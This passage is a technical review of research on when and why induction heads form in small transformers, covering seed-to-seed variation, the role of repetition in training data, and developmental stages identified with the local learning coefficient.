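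The way Trott measured onset could also produce an apparent effect of size. The score comes from the best head in each model, and the 14-million-parameter model has 24 heads while the 410-million-parameter model has 384. The highest of 384 scores will usually pass a given level sooner than the highest of 24, even if individual heads develop in the same way. Onset is the first point where the score's increase, relative to the increase in log updates, exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3, so a steeper curve will tend to have an earlier onset. Trott reports that the result holds for other thresholds and other definitions of onset, which makes the choice of threshold a less likely explanation but doesn't correct for the difference in the number of heads.

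The smallest models may account for much of the trend. Trott's smallest model has 14 million parameters, while the smallest in the regression has 50 million. For each size, Trott divided the average distance between its typical trajectory and those of the other sizes by the average spread among its own seeds. This ratio was 11.4 for the 14-million-parameter model and between 2.4 and 4.0 for the others, which fits the earlier finding that larger Pythia models learn simple tasks faster only up to a point.

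A previous-token head that forms earlier does not necessarily lead to an earlier induction head. When Singh and colleagues gave their network perfect previous-token attention, the phase change came only slightly sooner. The obvious next step is to calculate prefix-matching scores for the 36 runs studied by Trott, who ran the whole analysis on a laptop, so this would take very little compute.

### What stayed stable in fifty runs

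PolyPythias covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, including the original models. Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure induction heads or in-context learning. They found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve at about 1,000 updates and noted that Olsson and colleagues had placed the phase change at a similar number of tokens. They did not test accuracy between 1,000 and 3,000 updates, so the two changes can be said to coincide only roughly.

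Final accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, with two exceptions, but the individual answers were not. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original seed using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near 1,000 updates, fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that all the models begin by giving the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared ability. After that, two seeds can earn the same score by getting different questions right. Similarly, two models might have equal in-context learning scores on average but gain from context at different tokens.

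Van der Wal and colleagues compared the weights themselves by reducing each checkpoint to 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights. They then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints of each run into five states. In the four smaller models, runs with different seeds moved between states at similar times. For example, the 70-million-parameter runs left their first state at 6,000 updates on average, with a standard deviation of 600. All the 160-million-parameter runs left theirs at 2,000 updates, but this exact agreement is partly due to the checkpoints being 1,000 updates apart.

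The 410-million-parameter model was much less regular. Excluding the two worst runs, its first transition came at 18,000 updates on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600. Yet Trott found that another early change, the formation of previous-token heads, happened at about the same time in all nine new seeds of this model.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, and three methods picked them out:

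- Their final accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on tests where all models beat chance.
- Their training loss had sudden spikes.
- They moved backwards to an earlier state of the hidden Markov model, which no other run did.

The weight statistics of both runs departed from the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. This gave little early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates. Both runs are in Trott's sample, and Trott does not single out either as unusual. A run can therefore have a normal early phase, with previous-token heads forming on time, and still become unstable later.

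Van der Wal and colleagues note that the timing of two training events can vary too little across seeds to show whether the events are linked, a problem that also applies to induction heads. Researchers often look for a link by checking whether runs that are late for one event are also late for the other. If each event happens at nearly the same point in every run, only an intervention in training can test the link.

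### The same function in different weights

Singh and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of initial weights and data order. Their main findings held across five sets of initial weights, with slight differences. Changing the data-order seed made little or no difference.

The same may not hold for language models. The few-shot task draws its sequences from 78,400 combinations of characters and labels, so any two stretches of training look much alike. Ordinary text varies far more, with code in one document and a novel in the next. PolyPythias includes six further runs of the 160-million-parameter model that could show whether the result holds. Three change only the data and three change only the initial weights, but van der Wal and colleagues list these runs without analyzing them separately.

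Even when two seeds produce equivalent heads, each network writes the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so the heads are not interchangeable. Singh and colleagues trained networks from three different sets of initial weights until each had working previous-token heads in its first layer. They then reset one network to its initial weights and retrained its second layer, using a fixed, trained first layer from one of the three networks. The second layer learned much faster with its own network's first layer than with either of the other two.

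The second layer's initial weights happened to suit the first layer that had developed alongside them. Two runs can therefore have heads that perform the same functions in the same layers, even though their individual weights have little in common.

### When the seed decides the outcome

Results can differ greatly between seeds. In Reddy's few-shot task, when every possible label appeared in every context, an induction head formed with some seeds but not others. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied this sensitivity more generally in a small transformer on a synthetic task. The time networks took to acquire in-context learning had a long-tailed distribution, with a few runs taking far longer than the rest.

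The toy problem with three numbers, where a starting value of *s* gives a plateau of about 1/*s*, suggests how such a tail can arise. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.2 for each seed. Half the runs then have plateaus shorter than 10 units of time, but one in a hundred has a plateau longer than 500 because its starting value is very close to zero.

| Toy network | Median wait | Wait exceeded by 1 run in 10 | Wait exceeded by 1 run in 100 |
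|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, one head | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Three parts, one head | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Three parts, fastest of eight heads | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

With only two parts, the wait grows with the logarithm of 1/*s*, so an unlucky start adds little delay. The last row assumes that eight heads start independently and that the fastest one determines the wait. The long tail almost disappears, because all eight would have to start badly for the run to be late. Heads in a real network are not independent because they share earlier layers, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, this may partly explain why language models with many heads vary so little between seeds.

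A small sample can also easily miss runs whose phase change comes very late. None of the 18 runs by Aoyama and colleagues was far behind the others at its setting, but this rules out only a straggler rate above about 15%. If one run in 20 had a very late phase change, a sample of 18 could well include none.

Nguyen and Reddy also found that seeds split near a threshold of task diversity, which is roughly the number of different tasks in the training data. Below the threshold, networks memorize the tasks they have seen, and above it they learn to use the context. Close to it, some runs memorize and others learn to use the context.

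Their explanation is a race between two largely independent parts of the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. More tasks take longer to memorize, which gives the in-context solution more time to form before memorization has removed most of the loss. At the threshold, the two take about equally long, so a small difference in starting weights can decide which wins. Far from the threshold, the same difference only makes the winner form slightly earlier or later. On this account, the relative speed of learning determines the outcome, not a limit on how much the network can memorize.

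Near such a threshold, an average emergence point is misleading because some runs have none. The share of seeds that form the circuit is more useful, but estimating it takes many more runs than researchers usually train. In Reddy's experiment, two of six runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 78%.

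## Training data that hastens, delays or prevents induction heads

An induction head lowers the loss only on text that repeats itself, so a model gains from forming one only if tokens in its training data recur within a context and tend to be followed by the same token as before. If "Mrs" appears ten times in a chapter with ten different surnames, the repetition doesn't help predict the next surname.

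### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues turn the two conditions into numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeats where the next token is also the same as before. For a sequence of *n* tokens, with *c* counting how often a token *w* or an adjacent pair *b* occurs,

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

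In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. Two of the four repeats are reliable, so the reliability is 0.5.

A short calculation suggests that reliability should matter more. Suppose that a model without induction gives probability *q* to the token that came next last time, and that this token really comes next again with probability *r*. If the model learns to raise its probability from *q* to *r* and scales down the others to match, its average loss per token falls by

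$$f\left[r\ln\frac{r}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right]$$

where *f* is the frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles this gain. With *q* at 0.1, doubling the reliability from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the gain five and a half times as large. If *r* equals *q*, the gain is zero however often tokens recur.

### The formation boundary

Aoyama and colleagues first varied repetition in real text by selecting chunks of a web corpus so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair. They selected chunks rather than editing them because adding or deleting words would have broken the syntax. Lowering the share did not clearly change when induction heads began to form, but it left them weaker. When the share was only 30%, none formed in a billion tokens of training.

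This measure is crude, because a chunk with one repeated pair counts the same as a chunk with twenty. For finer control, the team generated artificial text from the pair statistics of the web corpus, using 10,000 different tokens and contexts of 64. The first half of each sequence had no repeats, and the generator imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models in this way, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities between 0.01 and 0.9. The best prefix-matching score at the end of training roughly followed

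$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(4.30\,[\,0.472\ln f+1.251\ln r+2.322\,]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The typical error was about 0.14. Setting the predicted score to one half gives a boundary between data that produces induction heads and data that doesn't:

$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.01, it rises to 0.89. It never drops below 0.156, which agrees with the finding that no heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. The score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. For example, a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination produced induction heads.

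The boundary is less sharp than the formula implies. Aoyama and colleagues report that heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where the formula predicts a score of only 0.24. They trained one model per combination, so the grid can't show whether the seed decides the outcome near the boundary, as it does in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments near the threshold between memorizing and using context. They also stopped training every model at one billion tokens, so some of the models without heads might have formed them later.

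### Word order, categories and the distribution of tokens

Repetition is not the only way in which real text differs from random tokens. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built artificial languages that varied three other properties:

- **Local dependency:** the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories:** tokens fall into groups whose members tend to precede similar tokens, somewhat as nouns do.
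- **Token distribution:** all tokens are equally common, or their frequencies follow a bell curve or a Zipf distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

The table shows whether induction heads formed, judged by the prefix-matching score. Each column gives the frequency first and then the reliability.

| Artificial language | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9 |
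|---|---|---|---|
| No local dependency | No | No | No |
| Local dependency, no categories | No | No | Yes |
| Local dependency and categories, uniform or bell curve | No | No | Yes |
| Local dependency and categories, Zipf | No | Yes | Yes |

Categories and a Zipf distribution therefore made a difference only near the boundary. With abundant, dependable repetition, heads formed without either.

The apparent need for local dependency is more doubtful, because the measures give conflicting results. In the languages without it, at 0.9 and 0.9, the prefix-matching score stayed low while logit attribution and both measures of recall were high. These models could evidently continue repeated patterns, perhaps by a mechanism that attends somewhere other than the expected token. Aoyama and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but they point out that imposing so much repetition makes the generated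 tokens depend on one another anyway. Languages without local dependency are also much less predictable, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty about the next token compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the others, so the comparison varies both local dependency and predictability.

Smaller disagreements between measures appeared elsewhere. In the grid of 60 models, attention and logit attribution gave the same boundary, but at 0.9 and 0.9 the attention score was very high while logit attribution was only moderate. Recall accuracy changed more gradually across the boundary and could be low even where both head scores were high. By accuracy, a model trained on natural text with a batch size of 512 also appeared not to have learned recall, although the correct token's average rank had improved abruptly. A study using accuracy alone would have recorded no phase change in that run.

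### Real corpora and tokenizers

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four public corpora, using GPT-2's tokenizer to split the text into tokens. The table gives averages for 64-token sequences. The last column gives the reliability at the boundary for each corpus's frequency, calculated from the formula.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
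| CC-100 (web pages) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile is above the boundary, but models trained on CC-100 with 64-token contexts also form induction heads, so the boundary can't be applied directly to the averages of a real corpus. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven, whereas the artificial text gave every token the same reliability. In real text, a head can learn from dependable cases, such as a surname split into two tokens, which repeats almost perfectly, even though a word like "the" is rarely a guide to the next word.

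The tokenizer also matters, because splitting words into more pieces creates more repeated pairs. On CC-100, reliability is 0.095 with the T5 tokenizer, which has about 32,000 different tokens, and 0.057 with Llama 3's, which has about 128,000. The Pile is an exception. GPT-2's tokenizer produces the most repetition there, probably because it splits runs of spaces in computer code into many identical tokens.

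These are measurements of text, and Aoyama and colleagues did not train models to compare the corpora or the tokenizers. Still, the Pile's greater repetition could help explain why the induction circuit was complete earlier in Pythia than in the OLMo models.

### Earlier evidence from sequences of images

The idea that in-context learning depends on the statistics of the data goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to be labeled. The characters came from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 kinds of character from many alphabets. Each kind, or class, kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the context.

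In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the class of the final character had already appeared three times. A second class also appeared three times, so picking the most common label would not work. In the other sequences, classes appeared at random, so with 1,600 classes the context would include the right label only about once in 200 sequences.

To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the model two unfamiliar classes, randomly labeled 0 and 1, and asked for the label of another example. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar classes whose labels did not appear in the context. Increasing the share of bursty sequences in training improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of sequences bursty, had the same effect, as did raising it again to 12,800 by rotating and flipping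 the images. Giving each class several possible labels or more varied drawings also favored in-context learning.

Models usually either memorized classes or used the context to identify new ones, but not both. Chan and colleagues trained a model to do both by drawing classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank *x* has a probability proportional to 1/*x*^α. At α = 0, all classes are equally rare, and the model only used the context. At high α, it mostly memorized. At α = 1, close to the value for natural languages, it memorized the ten most common classes and still used the context for new ones. With 12,800 classes, those ten make up about 29% of draws at α = 1, but fewer than one in a thousand at α = 0.

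Later work has narrowed these conclusions. Chan and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy and did not look for induction heads, which Reddy later found behind the same ability in a similar task. Making a sequence bursty raises both frequency and reliability, and Aoyama and colleagues found that these have unequal effects. Their results also suggest that a Zipf distribution helps mainly when repetition is scarce. Nguyen and Reddy describe a race between memorizing and using context, which could explain the effect of many rare classes, since these take longer to memorize.

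### When a simpler solution gets in the way

Chan's models could rely on memorized information. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) removed that option by generating each training sequence from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the current token alone sets the probabilities for the next. Each chain has two or three possible tokens, and its probabilities are newly drawn at random, so a model can infer them only from the sequence itself.

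The best strategy is close to counting pairs. If token *i* has already occurred *N* times with a token after it, and that token was *j* on *c* occasions, the estimated probability of *j* coming next is

$$\frac{c+1}{N+k}$$

where *k* is the number of possible tokens. With three possible tokens, if "2" has appeared seven times and "1" came next five times, the estimate is 6/10. A two-layer attention-only transformer learned to do almost exactly this. It formed the standard circuit, except that its second layer attended to every token that had come after an earlier copy of the current one, and so estimated the probabilities of all the continuations.

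The model reached this solution in a fixed order. It first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the context, and finally switched abruptly to using counts of token pairs. Before this switch, its loss stayed for a long time near the value that single-token counts achieve. A one-layer model never switched to pair counts. When the next token depended on the last two, a model with three heads per layer used single-token, pair and triple counts in turn, while models with one head per layer got no further than pairs.

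To test whether the intermediate solution helps, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-token counts are useless. With two tokens, for example, the counts are useless when both tokens are equally likely to repeat, because each then makes up about half of any long sequence. These models learned pair counts much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. The simpler solution therefore seems to delay the better one. The original paper says that it may, and the abstract of a later workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* states this more firmly.

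One possible explanation for the delay comes from a simplified model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which tokens the second layer matches. With two possible tokens, the first training step pushes the second layer toward matching identical tokens. But it pushes the first layer most strongly toward the current token, and less strongly toward each token further back. Attending to the current token while matching everything about equally amounts to counting single tokens. The weight for the previous token overtakes the rest only on the second step. The simplified model spends little or no time on the single-token solution, so it only tentatively explains the plateau in real transformers.

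Reddy's task led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Training began with a crude strategy of picking any label from the context, and most seeds failed without it. A plausible explanation for the difference is that some simple solutions share more with the induction circuit than others. Picking a label from the context trains the output stage, which the circuit needs, whereas counting single tokens pulls the first layer's attention away from the previous token. If this is right, removing an easy pattern from the data could speed up induction or prevent it, depending on the pattern.

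### Deleting and duplicating real training text

Recent experiments test the importance of repetition directly, by changing what language models train on. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads in four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters back to individual training samples. They estimated a sample's influence on a head as

$$-\nabla L^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla s$$

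where *L* is the loss on the sample, *s* is the head's induction score, the gradients cover only that head's weights, and *H* describes how the loss curves around them. The influence is positive if giving the sample more weight in training would raise the score.

The most influential samples had a lot of repeated structure, such as XML, LaTeX, code and database rows. Some were meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters. Data filters might well remove such text as junk.

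Chen, Luo and Pan then retrained the models through the period when induction heads form, keeping the original seeds and data order. Ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or held back the heads. Duplicating these samples made the heads form earlier. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. In-context learning, measured with a variant of the usual score, rose and fell with the heads. This supports a causal link between the two, although highly repetitive text could also teach a model to use context in other ways.

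The heads ended up about equally strong whether Chen, Luo and Pan added or removed influential samples. This seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues, who found weaker heads after training on text with fewer repeats, but they changed the data throughout training, while Chen, Luo and Pan changed it only for a limited period. The delay could also mean that the heads strengthened more slowly and so reached a given score later, even though they emerged at the same point.

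The same experiments suggest that the phase change comes from gradual accumulation rather than an unusual stretch of text. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, with no cluster just before the heads formed. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with others from as early as update 1,000 or as late as 2,000, and these worked too. Induction scores still rose when the model ignored a random 95% of the samples. Gradual accumulation helps to explain why reshuffling the data barely changes when the phase change happens.

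Artificial samples can have a similar effect. Chen, Luo and Pan used a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 samples most influential for the 14-million-parameter model, then generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models by the end of the period. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than its own. Artificial text worked better than real influential samples when few samples were added, but the real ones worked better when 100,000 were added, probably because they were more varied.

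### Preventing the heads

*Patterning* (2026) reports that giving more weight to text with induction patterns made the induction circuit form earlier and more strongly in a small language model, and that suppressing those patterns prevented it from forming.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on unaltered text from the Pile but ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The model had fewer and weaker induction heads and no phase change. After 5,000 updates, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause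 the drop.

This procedure leaves the frequency of repeats unchanged but reduces their reliability to zero, because copying an earlier continuation gives the wrong answer at every position that still counts toward the loss. Surprisingly, some copying survived. One source is near-matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which the procedure treats as different tokens. When Şahin and colleagues also ignored pairs made up of similar tokens, 52.5% of the total, accuracy on repeated sequences ended 89% below the ordinary model's, compared with 66% below for the milder version. Even under the milder version, the model's in-context learning score got worse during training, though the model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

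### Adding deliberate copies

Adding pure repetition to the training data has mixed benefits, although it should help if repetition drives induction. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. At first, a snippet came before half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained for as many updates as ordinary models of the same size.

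Sabry and Belz found that the two smaller models trained with the snippets had induction heads in earlier layers than the ordinary versions, by about three and two layers respectively. The pattern reversed in the largest model. They describe heads in earlier layers as "emerging earlier", but they examined only the finished networks, so the result does not show when the heads formed during training. The snippets also replaced natural text in the training data, and all the models trained with them predicted ordinary text less well.

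All these runs used a deduplicated version of the Pile, and induction heads still formed. This is unsurprising, because deduplication removes copies of a document elsewhere in the corpus, while induction depends on repetition within a single context. But Sabry and Belz did not train on the full Pile for comparison, so deduplication may still have a smaller effect.

They also trained on snippets whose second half reversed the first, as in A B C C B A. Heads that copy in reverse hardly appeared at any size. The standard circuit can't run in reverse because the head would have to find the token just before the earlier match, and a position in these models holds no information about what comes after it. In principle, a different mechanism could copy in reverse.

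The added copies seem to have made individual induction heads less important. Deleting the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered accuracy on a set of few-shot tasks by 23% in the smallest ordinary model, but by only 5% in the version trained with forward copies. At 1 billion parameters, the drops were 20% and 15%. Sabry and Belz suggest that early exposure to copying produces several heads that can substitute for one another, much like the surplus heads in Singh and colleagues' network.

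## Developmental stages measured with the local learning coefficient

Most of the results so far come from measures that researchers designed with induction heads in mind. Calculating a prefix-matching score, for example, requires knowing what an induction head does, and the score doesn't measure other changes in the same model. Researchers can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without this knowledge. It measures how freely a model's weights can change without raising its loss. Plateaus in the LLC curve divide training into developmental stages, which researchers can compare between runs.

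Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found five stages in the development of a small language model, with induction heads forming in the fourth (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2025, first released in 2024). The first four stages occurred in the same order under all five seeds. It is much less certain how closely the timing of those stages agreed across seeds.

### What the coefficient measures

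Suppose that training has reached weights *w*\* at a local minimum of the loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. In those cases, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2 to the power −λ. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, because the weights can move in many directions at little cost. Mathematicians call such a minimum degenerate.

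For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the weights with a loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², *w*₂ can take any nearby value, so the region is a strip whose width shrinks only as √ε.

| Loss near the minimum | Area shrinks as | LLC | Area left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | ε | 1 | 50% |
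| *w*₁² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 71% |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 71% |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 84% |

The steepness of the loss doesn't affect the LLC. With a loss of 100*w*₁² + *w*₂², the region with loss below ε is an ellipse with a tenth of the area of the disc for *w*₁² + *w*₂², but halving ε halves both areas. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the width of a basin. It is closer to half the number of weights that the model effectively uses. An ordinary direction in weight space contributes 1/2, an unused one contributes nothing, and a very flat-bottomed one contributes something in between. A network with 3.36 million weights and no degeneracy would have an LLC of about 1.68 million.

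### Why a jump to a more complex solution is expected

The idea that the LLC should reveal stages comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and revises it as examples arrive. After *n* examples, the probability of the region *W* around a minimum *w*\* depends on its free energy,

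$$F_n(W)=n\,\ell_n(w^{*})+\lambda(w^{*})\log n+\text{smaller terms}$$

where ℓₙ is the average loss on the examples. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm, so a simple solution can win at first and lose later to a more complex one that fits better.

An example with invented numbers shows how abrupt the switch is. Suppose that the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher. Ignoring the smaller terms, the two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. At 8,000 examples, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favor of the simple solution, and at 10,000 they are about 2,700 to 1 in favor of the complex one. The learner therefore switches from one to the other over a narrow range of example counts, and the LLC rises as the loss falls.

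Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, because a network trained by gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner and more updates are not the same as more examples. They cite an earlier experiment on small autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, in which both Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between solutions and the estimated LLC changed suddenly. The theory also explains delays differently from Singh and colleagues, who found that each part of the induction circuit gets little training signal until the others work. Both accounts predict plateaus, so finding plateaus doesn't favor either.

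### Estimating the coefficient and placing the boundaries

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. The estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) instead draws random weights near *w*\* and averages how much worse they do:

$$\hat\lambda(w^{*})=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^{*})\right)$$

The average runs over weights drawn with a probability proportional to

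$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^{*}\rVert^{2}\right)$$

Here β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ controls how tightly it stays near *w*\*. Each sampling step combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards *w*\* and random noise. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler easily reaches other weights with a low loss, so the average increase in loss and the estimate are both small.

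At each checkpoint of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 sampling steps, reusing the same noise each time to smooth the curve. This took about 200 hours on one GPU, compared with six to train the model. With fewer chains, sampling for each repeated run took about two hours on a TPU, another type of AI chip, which is close to the training time.

The estimator works well in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps and whose true coefficients are known. *The Local Learning Coefficient* compares estimates with true values in hundreds of these networks, the largest with 100 million weights. The right size for the sampling steps varied between networks and between regions of the same loss landscape. A bad choice can make the estimate explode or never settle. If the pull towards *w*\* is too weak, the sampler can move to weights with lower loss,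 and the estimate can be negative.

Hoogland and colleagues place the stage boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the update count. They put a boundary wherever the slope is zero or its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance. Once they have chosen the settings, the procedure needs no human judgment.

### Five stages in a small language model

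The language model has two attention-only layers with eight heads each and 3.36 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 updates on text from the Pile, with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, or about 5 billion tokens in total.

| Updates | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Pair statistics |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common token sequences |
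| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None identified |

The pair-statistics label comes from comparing the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the training data. The mismatch was smallest near update 900, at only 0.3 nats above the best possible value, so the model was then predicting much as a table of token-pair frequencies would.

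Two measures support the label "common token sequences". Deleting the model's position information made no difference before update 900 but hurt its predictions afterwards. The model also became much better at completing 1,000 common sequences of three or four tokens, compared with ordinary text at the same position. Many of these sequences are single words, because the model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens. For example, "Python" takes four tokens and "database" takes three.

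The evidence for the previous-token stage is that two first-layer heads attended to the preceding token. During the next stage, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose as the in-context learning score improved.

The changes do not fit neatly within the stage boundaries. Attention to the previous token had already increased in some heads before update 6,500, and it continued to rise in the two main heads throughout the induction stage. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads also started to connect long before either had its final attention pattern. Each stage is therefore named for its most visible change, but that part of the circuit was also developing at other times.

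The induction heads also formed much later than the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts. With 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula puts their emergence at about 1,400 updates, but the prefix-matching scores here rose mainly after 8,500. The learning rate was constant from the start, so warm-up can't explain the delay. Other differences could, including the small vocabulary, the narrower layers and the lack of MLPs. The induction stage runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, close to the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for their small models.

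### How much of the sequence needs a second layer

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version, which can't form the standard induction circuit. Early in training, it behaved almost the same as the two-layer model. At update 900, both came closest to pair statistics, began to benefit from position information and started to improve on common sequences. The second layer therefore doesn't seem to affect when these changes happen, at least to within the 100 updates between checkpoints in most of the analysis.

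The LLC agreed less closely between the two models. Update 900 is the first stage boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, whose estimated LLC seemed to decrease from update 400 to update 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this closely. They also used different sampling settings to estimate the two models' LLCs, which could have contributed to the difference. Matching stages by the order of their boundaries alone would have paired the wrong ones, so comparing architectures also requires the behavioral measures.

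### Five stages in a regression model

To test the method outside language, Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs and 52,000 parameters to perform linear regression. Each sequence has its own hidden random vector *t* with four components. The model receives up to eight inputs *x*, each with an output *y* equal to *t* · *x* plus noise, and has to predict each output from the input and the earlier examples. In-context learning here means inferring *t*.

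| Updates | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21 | Predicting zero |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12 | Worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44 | Further loss of robustness |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +4 | None identified |

The model began by predicting values near zero, the best it could do without using the examples, because the rules average to zero. The average squared prediction fell to 0.1, less than the noise in the outputs. The model then learned to use the examples, and its loss fell faster for later examples than for earlier ones. During this stage, it briefly became worse on later examples when it first improved on early ones.

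During the two stages in which the LLC fell, predictions for ordinary inputs kept improving while those for inputs much larger than usual got worse. Many of the weights that rescale the model's internal values shrank to zero, starting with those just before the output. The output came to depend on only a few dimensions, so changes to many other weights no longer affected it. That would lower the LLC, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that it explains part of the fall.

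These stages are evidence about the method but not direct evidence about when induction heads form. They resemble the language model's stages in one way, since both models learned the best prediction they could make from the current token alone before they made much use of earlier tokens.

### The same stages under five seeds

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds, changing the initial weights and the order of the batches. The first four language stages appeared in every run. The last stage split into two in three of the five runs, and late training generally varied more between runs. All five regression stages appeared in every run, with what they call "remarkably little variance".

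This is good evidence for a recurring order, but five runs can't rule out exceptions. Even if 45% of seeds departed from the usual order, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20. The plots of the repeated runs show only the loss and the LLC, so they directly confirm the pattern of rises and falls but not every label given to its stages.

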